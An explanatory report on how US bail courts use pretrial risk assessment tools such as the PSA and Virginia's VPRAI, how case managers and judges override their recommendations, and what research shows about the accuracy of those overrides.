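# Human discretion in algorithm-assisted bail decisions: case managers' overrides, judges' final authority, and how much the tool determines outcomes

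## How does a risk score reach a bail judge?

When police in the United States arrest someone and the case goes to court, a judge or magistrate decides where that person will wait for the case to end. This bail decision comes soon after the arrest, before any court has found the person guilty, and often takes only a few minutes. In many courts the judge uses a risk assessment tool, a formula that scores how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again after release. Most of these tools are short checklists. A staff member or a computer adds up points for things like age, past convictions and missed court dates.

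Many courts also turn the score into a recommendation, such as release without money bail. A case manager, who works for pretrial services, interviews the defendant, fills in the tool and reports to the judge. The case manager can advise the judge against the recommendation, and the judge can reject the recommendation, the case manager's advice or both. A departure from the tool's recommendation by either person is called an override.

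In the large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) study in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the judge chooses among four outcomes. Release on recognizance means that the defendant promises to return to court and goes home. Release with non-monetary conditions adds duties such as reporting to a case manager, and in this city it also covers "nominal bail", typically a deposit of one dollar. Money bail typically requires the defendant or a bail bondsman to put down 10% of the amount the judge sets. The fourth outcome is outright detention. People who cannot pay money bail stay in jail, so Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who fails to pay as detained.

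The judge is meant to guard against two kinds of pretrial misconduct, missing a court date and being arrested for a new offence before the case ends. Arizona and Iowa, for example, direct judges to consider both risks, while New York considers only the risk of missing court, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Judges are not supposed to consider guilt or punishment. Release is the usual result, at least for minor charges. The Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia reports initial release in 90% of misdemeanour cases and 38% of felony cases in fiscal year 2025 (*Release Rates for Pretrial Defendants in the Superior Court, Washington, DC*, 2026).

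Estimates of how widely courts use risk assessment tools depend on what is counted. Petis's *Pretrial Information Briefing* (2026), a presentation to Hawaii lawmakers from the R Street Institute, a policy research group, lists 23 other states under the use of pretrial risk assessment. It counts state bail laws, but many counties have adopted a tool without a state law requiring it. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* describes an older database that drew on places in 46 states and more than 1,000 counties. The tool discussed most below is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Implementing the PSA*, a list of users kept by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, names Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties and cities, some of which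 started as recently as 2024. Use may spread further. *States Rapidly Advancing Wide-Ranging Bail Reform* (2026), from ALEC, a group that promotes model bills to state legislators, describes an Oklahoma bill that would require courts to use a tool and document every departure from it.

### From arrest to score

Angelova and colleagues reproduce a redacted example of the reports that judges in the city they study received between 2016 and early 2020. The defendant is homeless and is charged with endangering the welfare of children. On scales from 1 to 6, the tool scores the defendant's risk of committing a new crime at 4 and risk of missing court at 5.

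Several people shape a case like this before anyone calculates a risk score. APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* sets out the usual sequence. A police officer decides whether to approach someone, and then whether to release, refer to services, cite or arrest them. Only an arrest leads to jail, where staff normally apply the tool. A prosecutor then decides whether to file charges, and often changes the ones the police chose. If the police had no warrant, a judge must also find probable cause for the arrest, generally within 48 hours. Any of these people can end the case or change the charge that the bail judge will see.

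New Jersey police run the PSA much earlier, within 30 minutes of an arrest and usually in a police car or station, according to *PSA New Jersey*, a page from Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a project critical of the tools. APPR's guide urges caution about using the PSA that early, because its designers built it for people already booked into jail and how well it assesses anyone else is unknown.

In Kentucky, two specialists share the work of assessing a defendant after booking (Darcy, 2026, *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*). A pretrial services specialist enters the police citation and interviews the defendant, and a risk assessment specialist scores the PSA. The pretrial services specialist then checks whether the defendant qualifies for release without a judge. Since 2017, such release has been mandatory for low- and moderate-risk defendants who are charged with non-violent, non-sexual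 misdemeanours and meet the protocol's criteria. For everyone else, the specialist must call a judge within 24 hours of booking.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the checklist covers the defendant's current age, age at first arrest, earlier convictions, the number and type of charges, and whether the person is already on probation, parole or pretrial release. Each item carries a fixed number of points. The total for missed court can run from 0 to 73 and the total for new crime from 0 to 30, and the tool sorts each total into one of six bands. The judge sees only the bands, so two defendants with different totals can look identical, although judges have been trained in the scoring and could rebuild the totals from the factors in the report. Angelova and colleagues find that, among released defendants, these simple scores predict misconduct about as well as a much more complex machine-learning model.

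### The PSA, and tools that need an interview

The PSA needs no interview. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine factors:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- a charge already pending at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a missed court date in the past two years
- an older missed court date
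- a past sentence to incarceration

The tool uses different subsets of these factors to make three predictions. It uses four factors to score the risk of missing court and seven to score the risk of a new arrest, both on a scale from 1 to 6. It uses five to predict a new violent arrest, and the judge sees that prediction only as a flag that is present or absent. The tool does not use race or gender.

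The risk scores are calculated by simple addition. *PSA Scoring Grids*, a copy of the points table from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, scores the risk of missing court by adding 1 point for a pending charge, 1 for any prior conviction, 2 for one missed date in the past two years or 4 for two or more, and 1 for an older missed date, up to a maximum of 7. For the risk of a new arrest, a pending charge adds 3 points, being under 23 adds 2, and a prior felony conviction adds only 1. A 22-year-old with an open case and no convictions starts with 5 points, more than an older defendant gets for having both a felony and a misdemeanour conviction.

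APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from calculating the scores by hand because of the risk of error. It also forbids merging the three scores into one and requires each report to show the result for every factor. Staff still exercise judgement over the inputs. In most places, according to APPR, they search local databases and mark which factors apply, including whether the current offence counts as violent. A missed record or a doubtful classification can change the score, and the judge may be unable to tell.

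New York City's tool differs in relying partly on what the defendant tells an interviewer. Under the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment*, updated in March 2026, everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points for eight factors. Six come from the criminal record. The other two are how long the person has lived at their last two addresses and whether they can give a phone number. A person with no address loses 5 points, and one with no phone loses 3. For someone with a clean record, lacking both lowers the score from 25 to 17 and the estimated chance of making every court date from 96% to 72%. Staff may try to verify the answers, but verification does not affect the score. If the interview items are incomplete, the assessment is considered incomplete and the court receives it for information only.

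That dependence matters because interviews often do not happen. U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Services Interviews and Types of Pretrial Services Reports* (2025) records interviews in only 52% of some 81,000 federal cases in the year to September 2025, although pretrial staff produced a report before the bail decision in 94% of the 81,000. A records-only tool like the PSA can assess defendants who were not interviewed, but it leaves out housing, work and family, which an interview might bring up.

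### From score to recommendation

A score of 4 is a prediction. It does not tell a judge what to do, and some further rule has to connect it to an action. That rule is the decision matrix, a locally chosen table that turns scores, and sometimes the charge, into a recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city it works like this:

| Scores | Recommendation | Approximate share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
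| Lowest on both scales | Release on recognizance | 25% |
| Moderate | Release with regular phone check-ins | 11% |
| Moderate, up to 5 for new crime | Release with in-person reporting | 48% |
| 6 for new crime, whatever the score for missed court | Detention | 16% |

The defendant with a 4 and a 5 falls in the third row, the most common one. Even a 6 for missed court would not have led to a recommendation to detain, because only the new-crime score can do that. Money bail is not in the table, so a judge who sets it is choosing something the tool never recommends.

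Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that people tend to use the word "algorithm" for both scores and recommendations without distinguishing them, although the same prediction can lead to many different recommendations. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment*, a leaflet on Fresno County's website, pairs a PSA score of 6 for new arrest with release under pretrial services, while a 6 on the mid-Atlantic city's own tool brings a recommendation to detain. The two scales are not equivalent, but in both places local officials decided what to recommend for the top band. A change to the matrix alters the recommendation for every defendant in the affected band, which no single case manager or judge can do.

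Albright sorts the possible arrangements into four settings, from least to most reliant on the tool.

1. **No algorithm.** The judge decides from the police account, the criminal record and whatever the lawyers say.
2. **Score only.** The judge sees a prediction and no suggested action. Kentucky worked this way until June 2011.
3. **Score plus recommendation.** Kentucky moved here in June 2011, when a new policy recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. The mid-Atlantic city belongs here too.
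4. **Automatic rule.** The score dictates the outcome, with no human decision.

Bail courts rarely fit the fourth setting fully, but some come close in minor cases. Kentucky releases certain misdemeanour defendants without a judge. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, officials told interviewers in 2017 that pretrial staff could release low- and moderate-risk defendants without judicial review, according to Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *How Assessments are Used*. Kentucky now fits two settings, because defendants who do not qualify for automatic release go to a judge who sees both a score and a recommendation.

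The charge can affect the recommendation even where it doesn't affect the score, as in New York City. The recommendation there depends on the score and on the most serious charge at arraignment, the hearing where the defendant first answers the charges in court. The arrest charge does not count, according to the agency's guide. A prosecutor who files a lesser charge than the police did can therefore change the recommendation.

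### The case manager's report and the hearing

The mid-Atlantic judge receives a report that shows the two scores, the recommendation and the factors behind them on one page. The report also contains private information, which the judge or case manager can see but the tool does not use. This includes the defendant's race and gender, a detailed description of the charges, where the defendant lives and any telephone number. In the redacted example, the judge can see that the defendant is homeless, which did not affect the scores.

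The case manager disagreed with the tool and recommended a harsh override, a departure towards detention or stricter conditions. City rules allow harsh overrides only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. The report gives three reasons: the defendant poses a threat to a victim, a witness or the community; there is evidence of mental illness that may prove harmful to the defendant or others; and the defendant is already on pretrial release for similar charges. The checklist has no item for the first two. The third overlaps with the score, because the tool already counts whether a defendant is on pretrial release. Only the similarity of the charges is new, so a judge who treats the whole reason as new information will count the pretrial release twice.

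The tool recommends release with in-person reporting, the case manager recommends something harsher, and the judge in this city has little other information. The judges generally decide from the report before the hearing starts, without having spoken to the defendant or either lawyer. The defendant then appears by video from the jail for a hearing that generally lasts less than five minutes. The prosecutor is almost never there, and the judge typically asks no questions.

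Other courts give the judge more information. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues ran their experiment, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or the criminal record. A Kentucky judge who takes the specialist's call gets the police citation and the defendant's record along with the scores. Where the law requires a separate hearing before a judge can order detention, it typically takes place within a few days. APPR's guide presents the federal version of this hearing as a model. The defendant has a lawyer and can present evidence, and the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that detention is needed.

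Defendants who are detained at first are often released before trial. In the District of Columbia, this happened in half of the 3,316 cases in fiscal 2025 in which the defendant was initially held, according to the District's Pretrial Services Agency.

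## In which cases may a case manager depart from the tool's recommendation?

Virginia's case managers used to decide for themselves what to recommend, because no rule linked the risk assessment tool's score to a recommendation. VanNostrand, Rose and Weibrecht (2011) called the results "subjective" in *In Pursuit of Legal and Evidence-Based Pretrial Release Recommendations and Supervision*. Case managers must now start from the state's decision matrix, the Praxis, and the override rules determine how much discretion they keep.

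### Virginia: a written reason and a 15% cap

The state's tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), scores defendants on eight factors, up to a maximum of 14 points, and sorts the totals into six risk levels. The manual for case managers, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), sets out a matrix that combines the risk level with the most serious charge. The matrix recommends release for everyone at Levels 1 and 2 and detention for everyone at Level 6. At the levels in between, it recommends detention from Level 3 upwards for defendants charged with a violent felony or a firearm offence, and at Level 5 for those charged with a violent misdemeanour.

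The case manager sees this result and then enters their own recommendation: release, detain or no recommendation. If it differs from the matrix's, they must enter a reason. Each pretrial agency may override the matrix in at most 15% of cases.

The manual does not list acceptable reasons for an override. Under the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), a case manager may override the recommendation only in line with the local agency's policy, and a supervisor or manager should approve. When asked whether all agencies could share a single set of criteria, the department replied that staff should make overrides individually, and it offered no criteria. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, counts 35 pretrial agencies in Virginia, so one agency may accept a reason that another rejects.

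The 15% cap applies to the agency as a whole, not to each case manager. An agency that makes 1,000 recommendations a year can override 150, and one case manager could be responsible for most of them. Harsh and lenient overrides both count toward the cap. Riley interviewed 74 people in and around pretrial work, including a Virginia case manager who overrode the tool so often that the state questioned him, though he was never sanctioned.

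Case managers can also get around the cap on overrides by using the box for "mitigating/aggravating considerations" in the report to the judge, where they can put anything about the defendant's risk that the eight factors miss. A case manager can agree with the matrix on the form and argue against it in the box. Riley describes these written explanations as one way to avoid the cap, since they do not count as overrides.

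Virginia is stricter about supervision levels. Once a judge has ordered supervision, the matrix suggests one of four levels, from court reminders and record checks up to weekly meetings. The case manager can move the defendant up or down by only one level, must give a reason, and works under a second 85% minimum. Changes to the release recommendation have no similar limit on size, and even the largest, from "release without supervision" to "detain", counts as one override.

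The matrix gives case managers no recommendation to override when the charge is murder, manslaughter, an attempt at either, a probation violation, contempt of court or escape. The department tells each agency to write its own policy for these cases. Local staff therefore have the most freedom in these cases, which include the most serious charges.

The matrix covers other serious charges. In 2018, some agencies were worried that it sometimes recommended release for certain charges on which state law presumed detention. The department replied that its recommendations are based on risk and charge category, do not account for the legal presumption, and do not bind the court. It advised agencies to agree with local officials on a standard statement acknowledging that the presumption might apply. This would inform the judge of the presumption without an override.

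### Listed grounds in the mid-Atlantic city and Nevada

The mid-Atlantic city limits overrides only case by case, while Virginia also sets a quota. Case managers in the city can also note aggravating factors that would support an override. Angelova and colleagues find that they do so in about 10% of cases, mostly because they think the defendant may harm someone in the community.

Nevada's scoring form lists the grounds for an override. The Supreme Court of Nevada's *Order Adopting Statewide Use of the Nevada Pretrial Risk Assessment* introduced the tool in every judicial district in 2019, in two slightly different versions. Both include a question about whether the assessor is overriding the result, with boxes for the reasons: mental health, disability, gang member, flight risk, a prior record more severe than scored, a prior record less severe than scored, and "other", with space to explain.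 At the end is a signature line for a supervisor or someone the supervisor has designated.

In Nevada, unlike in Virginia, an override replaces the risk level itself. The assessor might change "moderate" to "higher", for example, and the judge receives a "final recommended risk level", which makes it harder to separate the tool's prediction from the assessor's opinion. Nevada's form also sets no cap on overrides. In pilot results from early 2017 published by Nevada Courts, staff in Washoe County overrode 26% of cases, more than Virginia's limit would have allowed, and always raised the risk level.

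The grounds that appear in these places differ in how much they add to the score:

| Ground | Where it appears | Does the tool already count it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental illness | Mid-Atlantic city, Nevada | No |
| Threat to a victim, a witness or the community | Mid-Atlantic city | No |
| Gang membership or disability | Nevada | No |
| Already on release for similar charges | Mid-Atlantic city | Partly: it counts being on release |
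| Record more or less serious than it looks | Nevada; Virginia, as a mitigating factor | Partly: it counts the record |
| Flight risk | Nevada | Yes: the tool exists partly to predict missed court dates |
| Alcohol abuse | Virginia, as an aggravating factor | No |
| High blood alcohol | Nevada, under "other" | Partly: it counts repeated past arrests for drink or drugs |

A threat to a victim is probably the best reason on the list. A defendant with a clean record may have threatened a former partner, and a checklist of past convictions would not capture that. Even then, Virginia's form lets the case manager recommend release on condition that the defendant has no contact with the victim, instead of detention.

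"Flight risk" is a weaker reason, because it restates the tool's prediction without adding a fact the tool missed. It would be more useful if the assessor had to record what prompted the concern, such as a one-way ticket. Citing the charge raises a similar problem in Virginia, where the matrix already treats a violent felony more severely than other charges. A case manager who recommends detention simply because the charge is a violent felony counts it twice.

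Case managers can use the two boxes about the record to correct this kind of error in either direction. Virginia's manual gives the example of a defendant whose criminal history is 20 years old. The tool adds 2 points for any past conviction that could have led to jail, however old, so the age of the conviction is new information and a reason for leniency.

### How drug use can count more than once

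In bail cases, Virginia uses substance abuse as an item on the checklist, as a reason to override the tool's recommendation, and as a reason for treatment or testing.

On the VPRAI, "history of drug abuse" adds 2 points out of 14, as much as a criminal record and twice as much as two or more violent convictions. The manual defines drug abuse as persistent use and chronic abuse of illegal drugs, or of prescription drugs taken illegally. Alcohol and marijuana do not count. Any one of several signs can be enough for a "yes", including an admission, more than one drug conviction, or treatment at any time in the past.

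Case managers read this item differently. One case manager Riley interviewed looked for explicit evidence such as drug counselling, convictions or failed tests. Another, in a different part of the state, relied on conversation and asked follow-up questions, because "a while" might mean two or three years to her and three days to someone with an addiction. The same defendant could get 2 points from one of them and none from the other.

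Neither Virginia nor Nevada lists drug use as a designated ground for an override, so case managers raise it in the open-ended parts of the form. Virginia's manual does mention alcohol abuse. Its example of an aggravating factor is a defendant with no history of drug abuse but "a long history of alcohol abuse". The checklist leaves alcohol out, so a case manager who mentions it gives the judge new information.

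The checklist published by Nevada Courts adds 2 points for multiple arrests in the past ten years involving drugs, alcohol or drunkenness, which can move someone from low risk (up to 3 points) to moderate. High blood alcohol was also among the most frequent override reasons in the 2017 pilot. For a defendant with several past arrests for drunkenness, drinking could therefore raise the score, and an override could then raise the risk level again. The blood alcohol reading adds information that the score doesn't include, but it describes the defendant's condition on one day, while the tool is meant to predict behaviour over the whole wait for trial.

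Kentucky is more explicit about substance abuse. According to Riley, the state's Supreme Court directs case managers to report on a defendant's "history relating to drug or alcohol abuse", along with finances, past conduct, criminal record and court attendance. The directive doesn't cover overrides, but Riley found that such reports give staff a lot of room to persuade the judge to depart from the recommendation. Kentucky's tool, the PSA, has no item for drug use, so a case manager who reports an addiction adds information that the score reflects only through any drug convictions.

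In Virginia, drug use can also lead to conditions of release. The form lists seven common ones, such as avoiding drugs and excessive alcohol, and taking drug and alcohol tests.

Suppose that a defendant faces a charge of felony heroin possession, has two earlier convictions for possession and has no job. The points work out like this:

- 3 for a felony drug charge
- 2 for a criminal record
- 1 for unemployment
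- 2 for a history of drug abuse, which the two convictions can be enough to establish

The last item raises the total from 6 (Level 3) to 8 (Level 4). For a non-violent felony, the matrix recommends release at both levels, with a meeting once a month at Level 3, and a meeting every other week plus special conditions "as needed" at Level 4, which can include drug testing. For someone charged with a violent felony, the same 2 points can change the recommendation from release to detention, because the matrix recommends release at a total of 3 or 4 and detention at 5 or 6.

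In the heroin example, 7 of the 8 points come from drugs. That overlap may be justified within the score because, according to the manual, the designers weighted each factor by how well it independently predicted failure, which should limit the overlap between items. An override has no such adjustment. If the case manager recommends detention because the defendant uses heroin, the drug use counts a fourth time, having already counted in the charge, the record and the drug item.

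The case manager could still legitimately add details that the drug item misses. The item is a yes-or-no question, so a person who finished treatment ten years ago can get the same 2 points as a person who injected heroin this morning. The weight reflects the typical defendant with a "yes", so what the case manager knows about a defendant matters only where it differs from the typical case. For example, daily heroin use that has led to missed appointments could be a reason for an override, but a drug problem alone could not, because the tool has already counted it.

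In Virginia, drug testing can lead staff to increase a defendant's supervision. The lowest level requires no visits to the pretrial office, so if the judge orders drug tests that must be done there, the department tells staff to move the defendant to the next level, which also requires a monthly meeting. Staff record this as a judicial override. The department also discusses a defendant whose assessment showed no substance abuse but who fails a test a week after release and admits to ten years of use. It urges caution about changing the original assessment but allows staff to increase supervision based on new facts.

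Each added condition also gives a defendant another way to fail supervision. VanNostrand and colleagues report that Virginia agencies closed over 18,000 supervision cases in the 2009 fiscal year. Of these, 3.9% ended because the defendant missed court, 3.3% because of a new arrest and 6.8% because of a technical violation (breaking a condition of release). A failed drug test can count as a technical violation, so a defendant can fail supervision over drug use despite attending every hearing and not being arrested again.

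### Is a daily heroin user safer in jail?

Several case managers Riley interviewed thought that people with drug addictions were safer in jail than at home, whatever the tool recommended. One described a daily heroin user with no home, job, friends or family. She said that if she let that person out, they would "end up right back here or dead". Riley notes that another case manager with similar motives might recommend release with drug counselling.

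The case manager gives two reasons, which bail law treats differently. "Right back here" predicts another arrest, which is one of the things bail is supposed to prevent, while "dead" concerns the defendant's own welfare. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows judges to consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on missed court dates or new arrests. The Nevada statute that the state's Supreme Court cites in its order is broader. It refers to protecting "the health, safety and welfare of the community", but this still concerns the community rather than the defendant.

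The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies' *Pretrial Standards* (2024) are even harder to reconcile with her argument. They list the goals of bail as maximising release, court appearance and public safety. They also prohibit release conditions that serve any purpose other than court appearance and public safety, including rehabilitation. If a court should not order someone into treatment purely for their own good, it is hard to see how it could jail them for that reason.

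Her prediction of another arrest is not enough to justify detention under these standards either. They would allow detention only after a hearing at which the court considers less restrictive options, and only if the court finds clear and convincing evidence of an "unmanageable risk" that the defendant will commit a dangerous or violent crime or wilfully fail to appear. Possessing heroin would not normally count as a dangerous or violent crime, and someone who misses court because addiction has made their life chaotic may not have done so wilfully. The standards also oppose discriminatory outcomes based on socioeconomic status, so homelessness and unemployment are hard to defend as reasons for keeping a person in jail.

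These standards come from a professional association and are not law, and Virginia does not follow them closely. Its matrix recommends detention for everyone at Level 6, even people charged with a non-violent misdemeanour. A case manager there who wanted to comply with the standards would sometimes need to make a lenient override.

The best way to defend the case manager is to drop the argument about death and rely on the risk of missing court. The same standards endorse an "adjusted actuarial approach", in which staff score the defendant and then use what they learned in the background investigation to shape the recommendation. What she learned goes beyond the score, because the VPRAI counts drug history and unemployment but not homelessness or the lack of anyone who could remind the defendant of a court date. An earlier version counted how long a person had lived at the same address, but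 the current one does not.

She could also point out that the mid-Atlantic city's report form lists a danger of self-harm from mental illness as a reason. That reason fits poorly with the limits on what the city's judges may consider, but a case manager who ticked it would be following local procedure. She also had a practical point when she asked what she was "supposed to do" with such a person, because if no treatment place is free that day, the choice may be between jail and the street.

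This reply justifies more support or closer supervision, but to justify detention, she would also have to explain why reminders and frequent meetings would not get this person to court. Her claim that jail is safer needs evidence, and Riley's interviews show only that some case managers believe it.

The standards likewise allow counselling as a condition of release only if it is meant to get the defendant to court or protect the public. A voluntary referral doesn't have to meet this test, because the defendant can decline it without breaking any condition. For the heroin defendant at Level 4, Virginia's rules also offer a middle course in which the case manager, once the judge has ordered supervision, can raise it by one level, from a meeting every other week to one every week, and record the reason.

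## What do case managers do with their power to override?

Case managers in the mid-Atlantic city recommend an override in about 8% of cases, and Angelova and colleagues report that nearly all of these are recommendations to detain. The tool recommends detention in another 16% of cases, so the judge sees a recommendation to detain, from either the tool or the case manager, in almost 24% of cases.

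Virginia's case managers departed from the tool more often when the state was first testing its decision matrix. In *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015) randomly divided the state's 29 pretrial agencies into groups with and without the matrix and followed them for a year from July 2013. Case managers with the matrix agreed with it in 80% of 10,358 cases. In 19%, they made a harsh override, recommending money bail or no bail when the matrix recommended release without money up front. They made lenient overrides in less than 1% of cases.

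The matrix still made case managers more lenient overall. Case managers with the matrix recommended release without money up front in 38% of cases, compared with 24% in agencies without it. Their harsh overrides reversed part of the matrix's shift towards release.

The rate of harsh overrides also varied among agencies with the same matrix. Case managers made them in 15% of cases in one group of agencies and 23% in another. The second group was also trained in how to supervise defendants, but that should have had little effect on whom they recommended for release, so the gap probably reflects local habits.

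Washoe County's override rate was 26%, while a dashboard from Buncombe County, North Carolina, shows no overrides in 309 PSA assessments in September 2022. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found that case managers in a large southeastern county recommended detention in 78% of cases, although the local matrix contains no such recommendation.

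A count of zero overrides could mean that staff agreed with the tool every time, or that they expressed their disagreement somewhere other than the override box.

### Departures that no form records

Riley looked for that second kind of disagreement. She first interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, recruiting mainly from places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations. She then concentrated on Virginia, where every agency uses the same tool, and interviewed 48 people there, including 16 public defenders and one judge. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed case managers, sat in on bail hearings and went into two jails. Her interviews are good evidence of what case managers do and how they explain it, but not of how common each practice is.

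Riley counts as an override anything staff do to shift the tool's inputs or its result, even if the paperwork shows no disagreement. She describes these behaviours along four dimensions, which her fieldwork illustrates:

- Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour. A Virginia case manager who enters a different recommendation and writes a justification is following a formal procedure.
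- Traceability is whether a record exists and whether it can be tied to a particular case manager. The formal override goes into the state's case management system. A case manager who tries out several answers to one question probably leaves only the last one on file.
- Observability is who can see it happen. The judge can read a written comment, but neither the judge nor the public sees an interview inside a jail.
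- Enforceability is whether the behaviour breaks an explicit rule. An agency that overrides 20% of recommendations breaks Virginia's 15% cap. A case manager who puts the same doubts in the box for aggravating considerations does not.

The least visible way for case managers to influence a recommendation is to change the score. One in Virginia told Riley that when a defendant was on the cusp between two recommendations, they would "go back and play with" the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the case manager would sometimes "give it to them if I think it is legitimate". That sounds like leniency, and it would never appear in the override figures. If many case managers do this, the official counts overstate both how harsh staff are and how closely they follow the tool.

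Staff can also change the tool's recommendation unintentionally, without overriding it. Virginia's tool adds a point for unemployment, and one case manager understood "employed" to mean working at least 20 hours a week, with or without tax paperwork. A colleague in the same agency told Riley that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. If a defendant works 25 hours a week, faces a violent felony charge and has 4 points from the other items, the first case manager would arrive at a total of 4, and the matrix would recommend release. The second would arrive at 5, and the matrix would recommend detention.

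Tools that need no interview still leave some room for this, though less. The pretrial manager of a rural county told Riley that some counties in her state received finished PSA scores, some received the factors and added them up, and others worked from raw data. She called it "nuts" that the state agency had told them all to use the software's fields in whatever way made most sense to them.

Not being interviewed can hurt a defendant more than a disputed point. Virginia case managers decide whether a defendant is too drunk or too hostile to interview, and prosecutors and judges can later use that as a reason for detention. Case managers in one place suspected that jail officers reported defendants as having declined interviews to avoid arranging them. A public defender said that courts hold a note about uncooperativeness against a defendant, although not wanting to talk to a case manager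 has nothing to do with showing up for court.

Riley found that where there was no formal override policy, staff used informal means instead. The head of one pretrial service brought cake to the judges' meetings, built a good relationship with the judges, and got narratives written by her supervisors included in the case documents, where judges can easily see them but nobody counts them. The person who described this to Riley complained that the narratives were "not based in science or best practices".

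### Why case managers override

Some case managers don't override the tool's assessments. One told Riley that nobody ever should, because a tool used faithfully gives the best result. Those who do override gave her several reasons, and fear of blame was a common one.

One case manager said they recommend against bail for anyone charged with rape, in case the defendant is released and rapes somebody else, adding "Let the judge override me" so that "it can't come back on pretrial". Another mentioned "the optics" of child sexual abuse charges and did not recommend bail in those cases, but acknowledged that many of these defendants have no criminal record.

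The recorded overrides are lopsided partly because mistakes are easier to see when case managers recommend release. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the recommendation is on file, but nobody finds out whether someone detained on a case manager's recommendation would have come to every hearing.

In Virginia, overrides of this kind affect the defendants with the lowest scores, at Levels 1 and 2, because the current matrix already recommends detention for everyone else charged with a violent felony.

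A violent charge is not an obvious sign that a defendant will fail on release, either. Danner and colleagues examined 14,382 Virginia defendants under pretrial supervision. Of those facing violent charges, 9% missed court, had a new arrest or broke a condition of release, compared with 15% of the whole group and 23% of those facing drug charges. Judges had presumably already detained the violent defendants who worried them most, so the 9% is probably lower than it would be if all of them had been released. A case manager could also reasonably reply that one rape matters more than a great many missed hearings. That is an argument for accepting less risk, but it doesn't show that the tool has misjudged the risk.

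A case manager who recommends detention as self-protection, expecting the judge to correct it, may well find that the judge follows the recommendation instead. In the same experiment, the odds that a judge released someone without money up front were almost nine times as high when the case manager recommended it, after controlling for risk level, charge, race, sex and age. The recommendation can't account for all of that gap, because judges and case managers often react to the same facts.

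One agency found a way to avoid blame without overriding the tool. After prosecutors confronted its staff over recommendations to release, mostly in domestic violence and child sex cases, it put a disclaimer on every report that the tool generates its recommendations automatically and that they don't reflect anyone's professional opinion. The recommendation stays the same, but the disclaimer gives judges a reason to take it less seriously.

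Other case managers used a broader definition of safety than the tool's, one that included harm to the defendant, as in the case of the daily heroin user. Others worried about how little they knew about a defendant. One described a first arrest, for arson, where the tool recommended release because the defendant had no criminal history. The case manager saw the clean record as missing information rather than a good sign. The agency recommended release with a contract that committed the defendant to a plan with local community services. This departs from the tool's recommendation much less than detention would, and it addresses the case manager's worry.

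### Do overrides predict better than the score?

Bail courts are a poor place to test this. If the case manager recommends detention and the judge agrees, the defendant stays in jail and nobody learns whether he would have missed court. Supervision after conviction is easier to study, because the person lives in the community either way and an override only changes how closely an officer watches him.

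Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people on federal probation or supervised release. The federal tool scores 15 items and sorts people into four risk levels. Officers can move someone to a different level if a supervisor approves, and they did so for 10.6% of people. About 99% of these moves were to a higher risk level.

The researchers then checked which people police arrested in the next two years. Their main measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was arrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among the 27,480 people whose level officers changed, the AUC was 0.67 for the tool's original levels and 0.56 for the officers' levels.

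Much of that drop comes from one policy for people with sex offence convictions. They accounted for almost half of the overrides, and officers nearly always moved them to the top level. Because almost everyone in this group ended up on the same level, almost every comparison between them was a tie, and accuracy fell to 0.51. The 13,228 discretionary overrides, where officers used their own judgement and had to justify it, are a better guide to what case managers do in bail cases. Accuracy for these overrides fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

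Arrest rates for the people with discretionary overrides show where the officers went wrong:

| Risk level | Arrested within two years, by the tool's level | Arrested within two years, by the officer's level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 18.8% (only 32 people) | 21.7% |

Nearly everyone in the officers' low/moderate group had been rated low risk by the tool and moved up one step by an officer. These people had an arrest rate of 7.6%, about what the tool's original rating would predict. The officers' levels still have some predictive value, since arrests rise from the low/moderate group to the high group, but less than the tool's levels.

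The officers may have been right about these people, and closer supervision may then have kept them out of trouble. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. But that doesn't rule it out, because both figures describe the same people and the same arrests. Moving people between levels could not have changed the total, whatever effect supervision had.

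*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) offers better evidence on the objection. It studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores put them close to a change in supervision level. Officers made harsh overrides in 15% of these cases and lenient ones in 11%, so staff don't always override in the same direction. After adjustment for background, criminal record and other factors, harsh overrides were associated with 5 to 8 percentage points fewer people arrested within three years, while lenient overrides were not associated with a significant difference.

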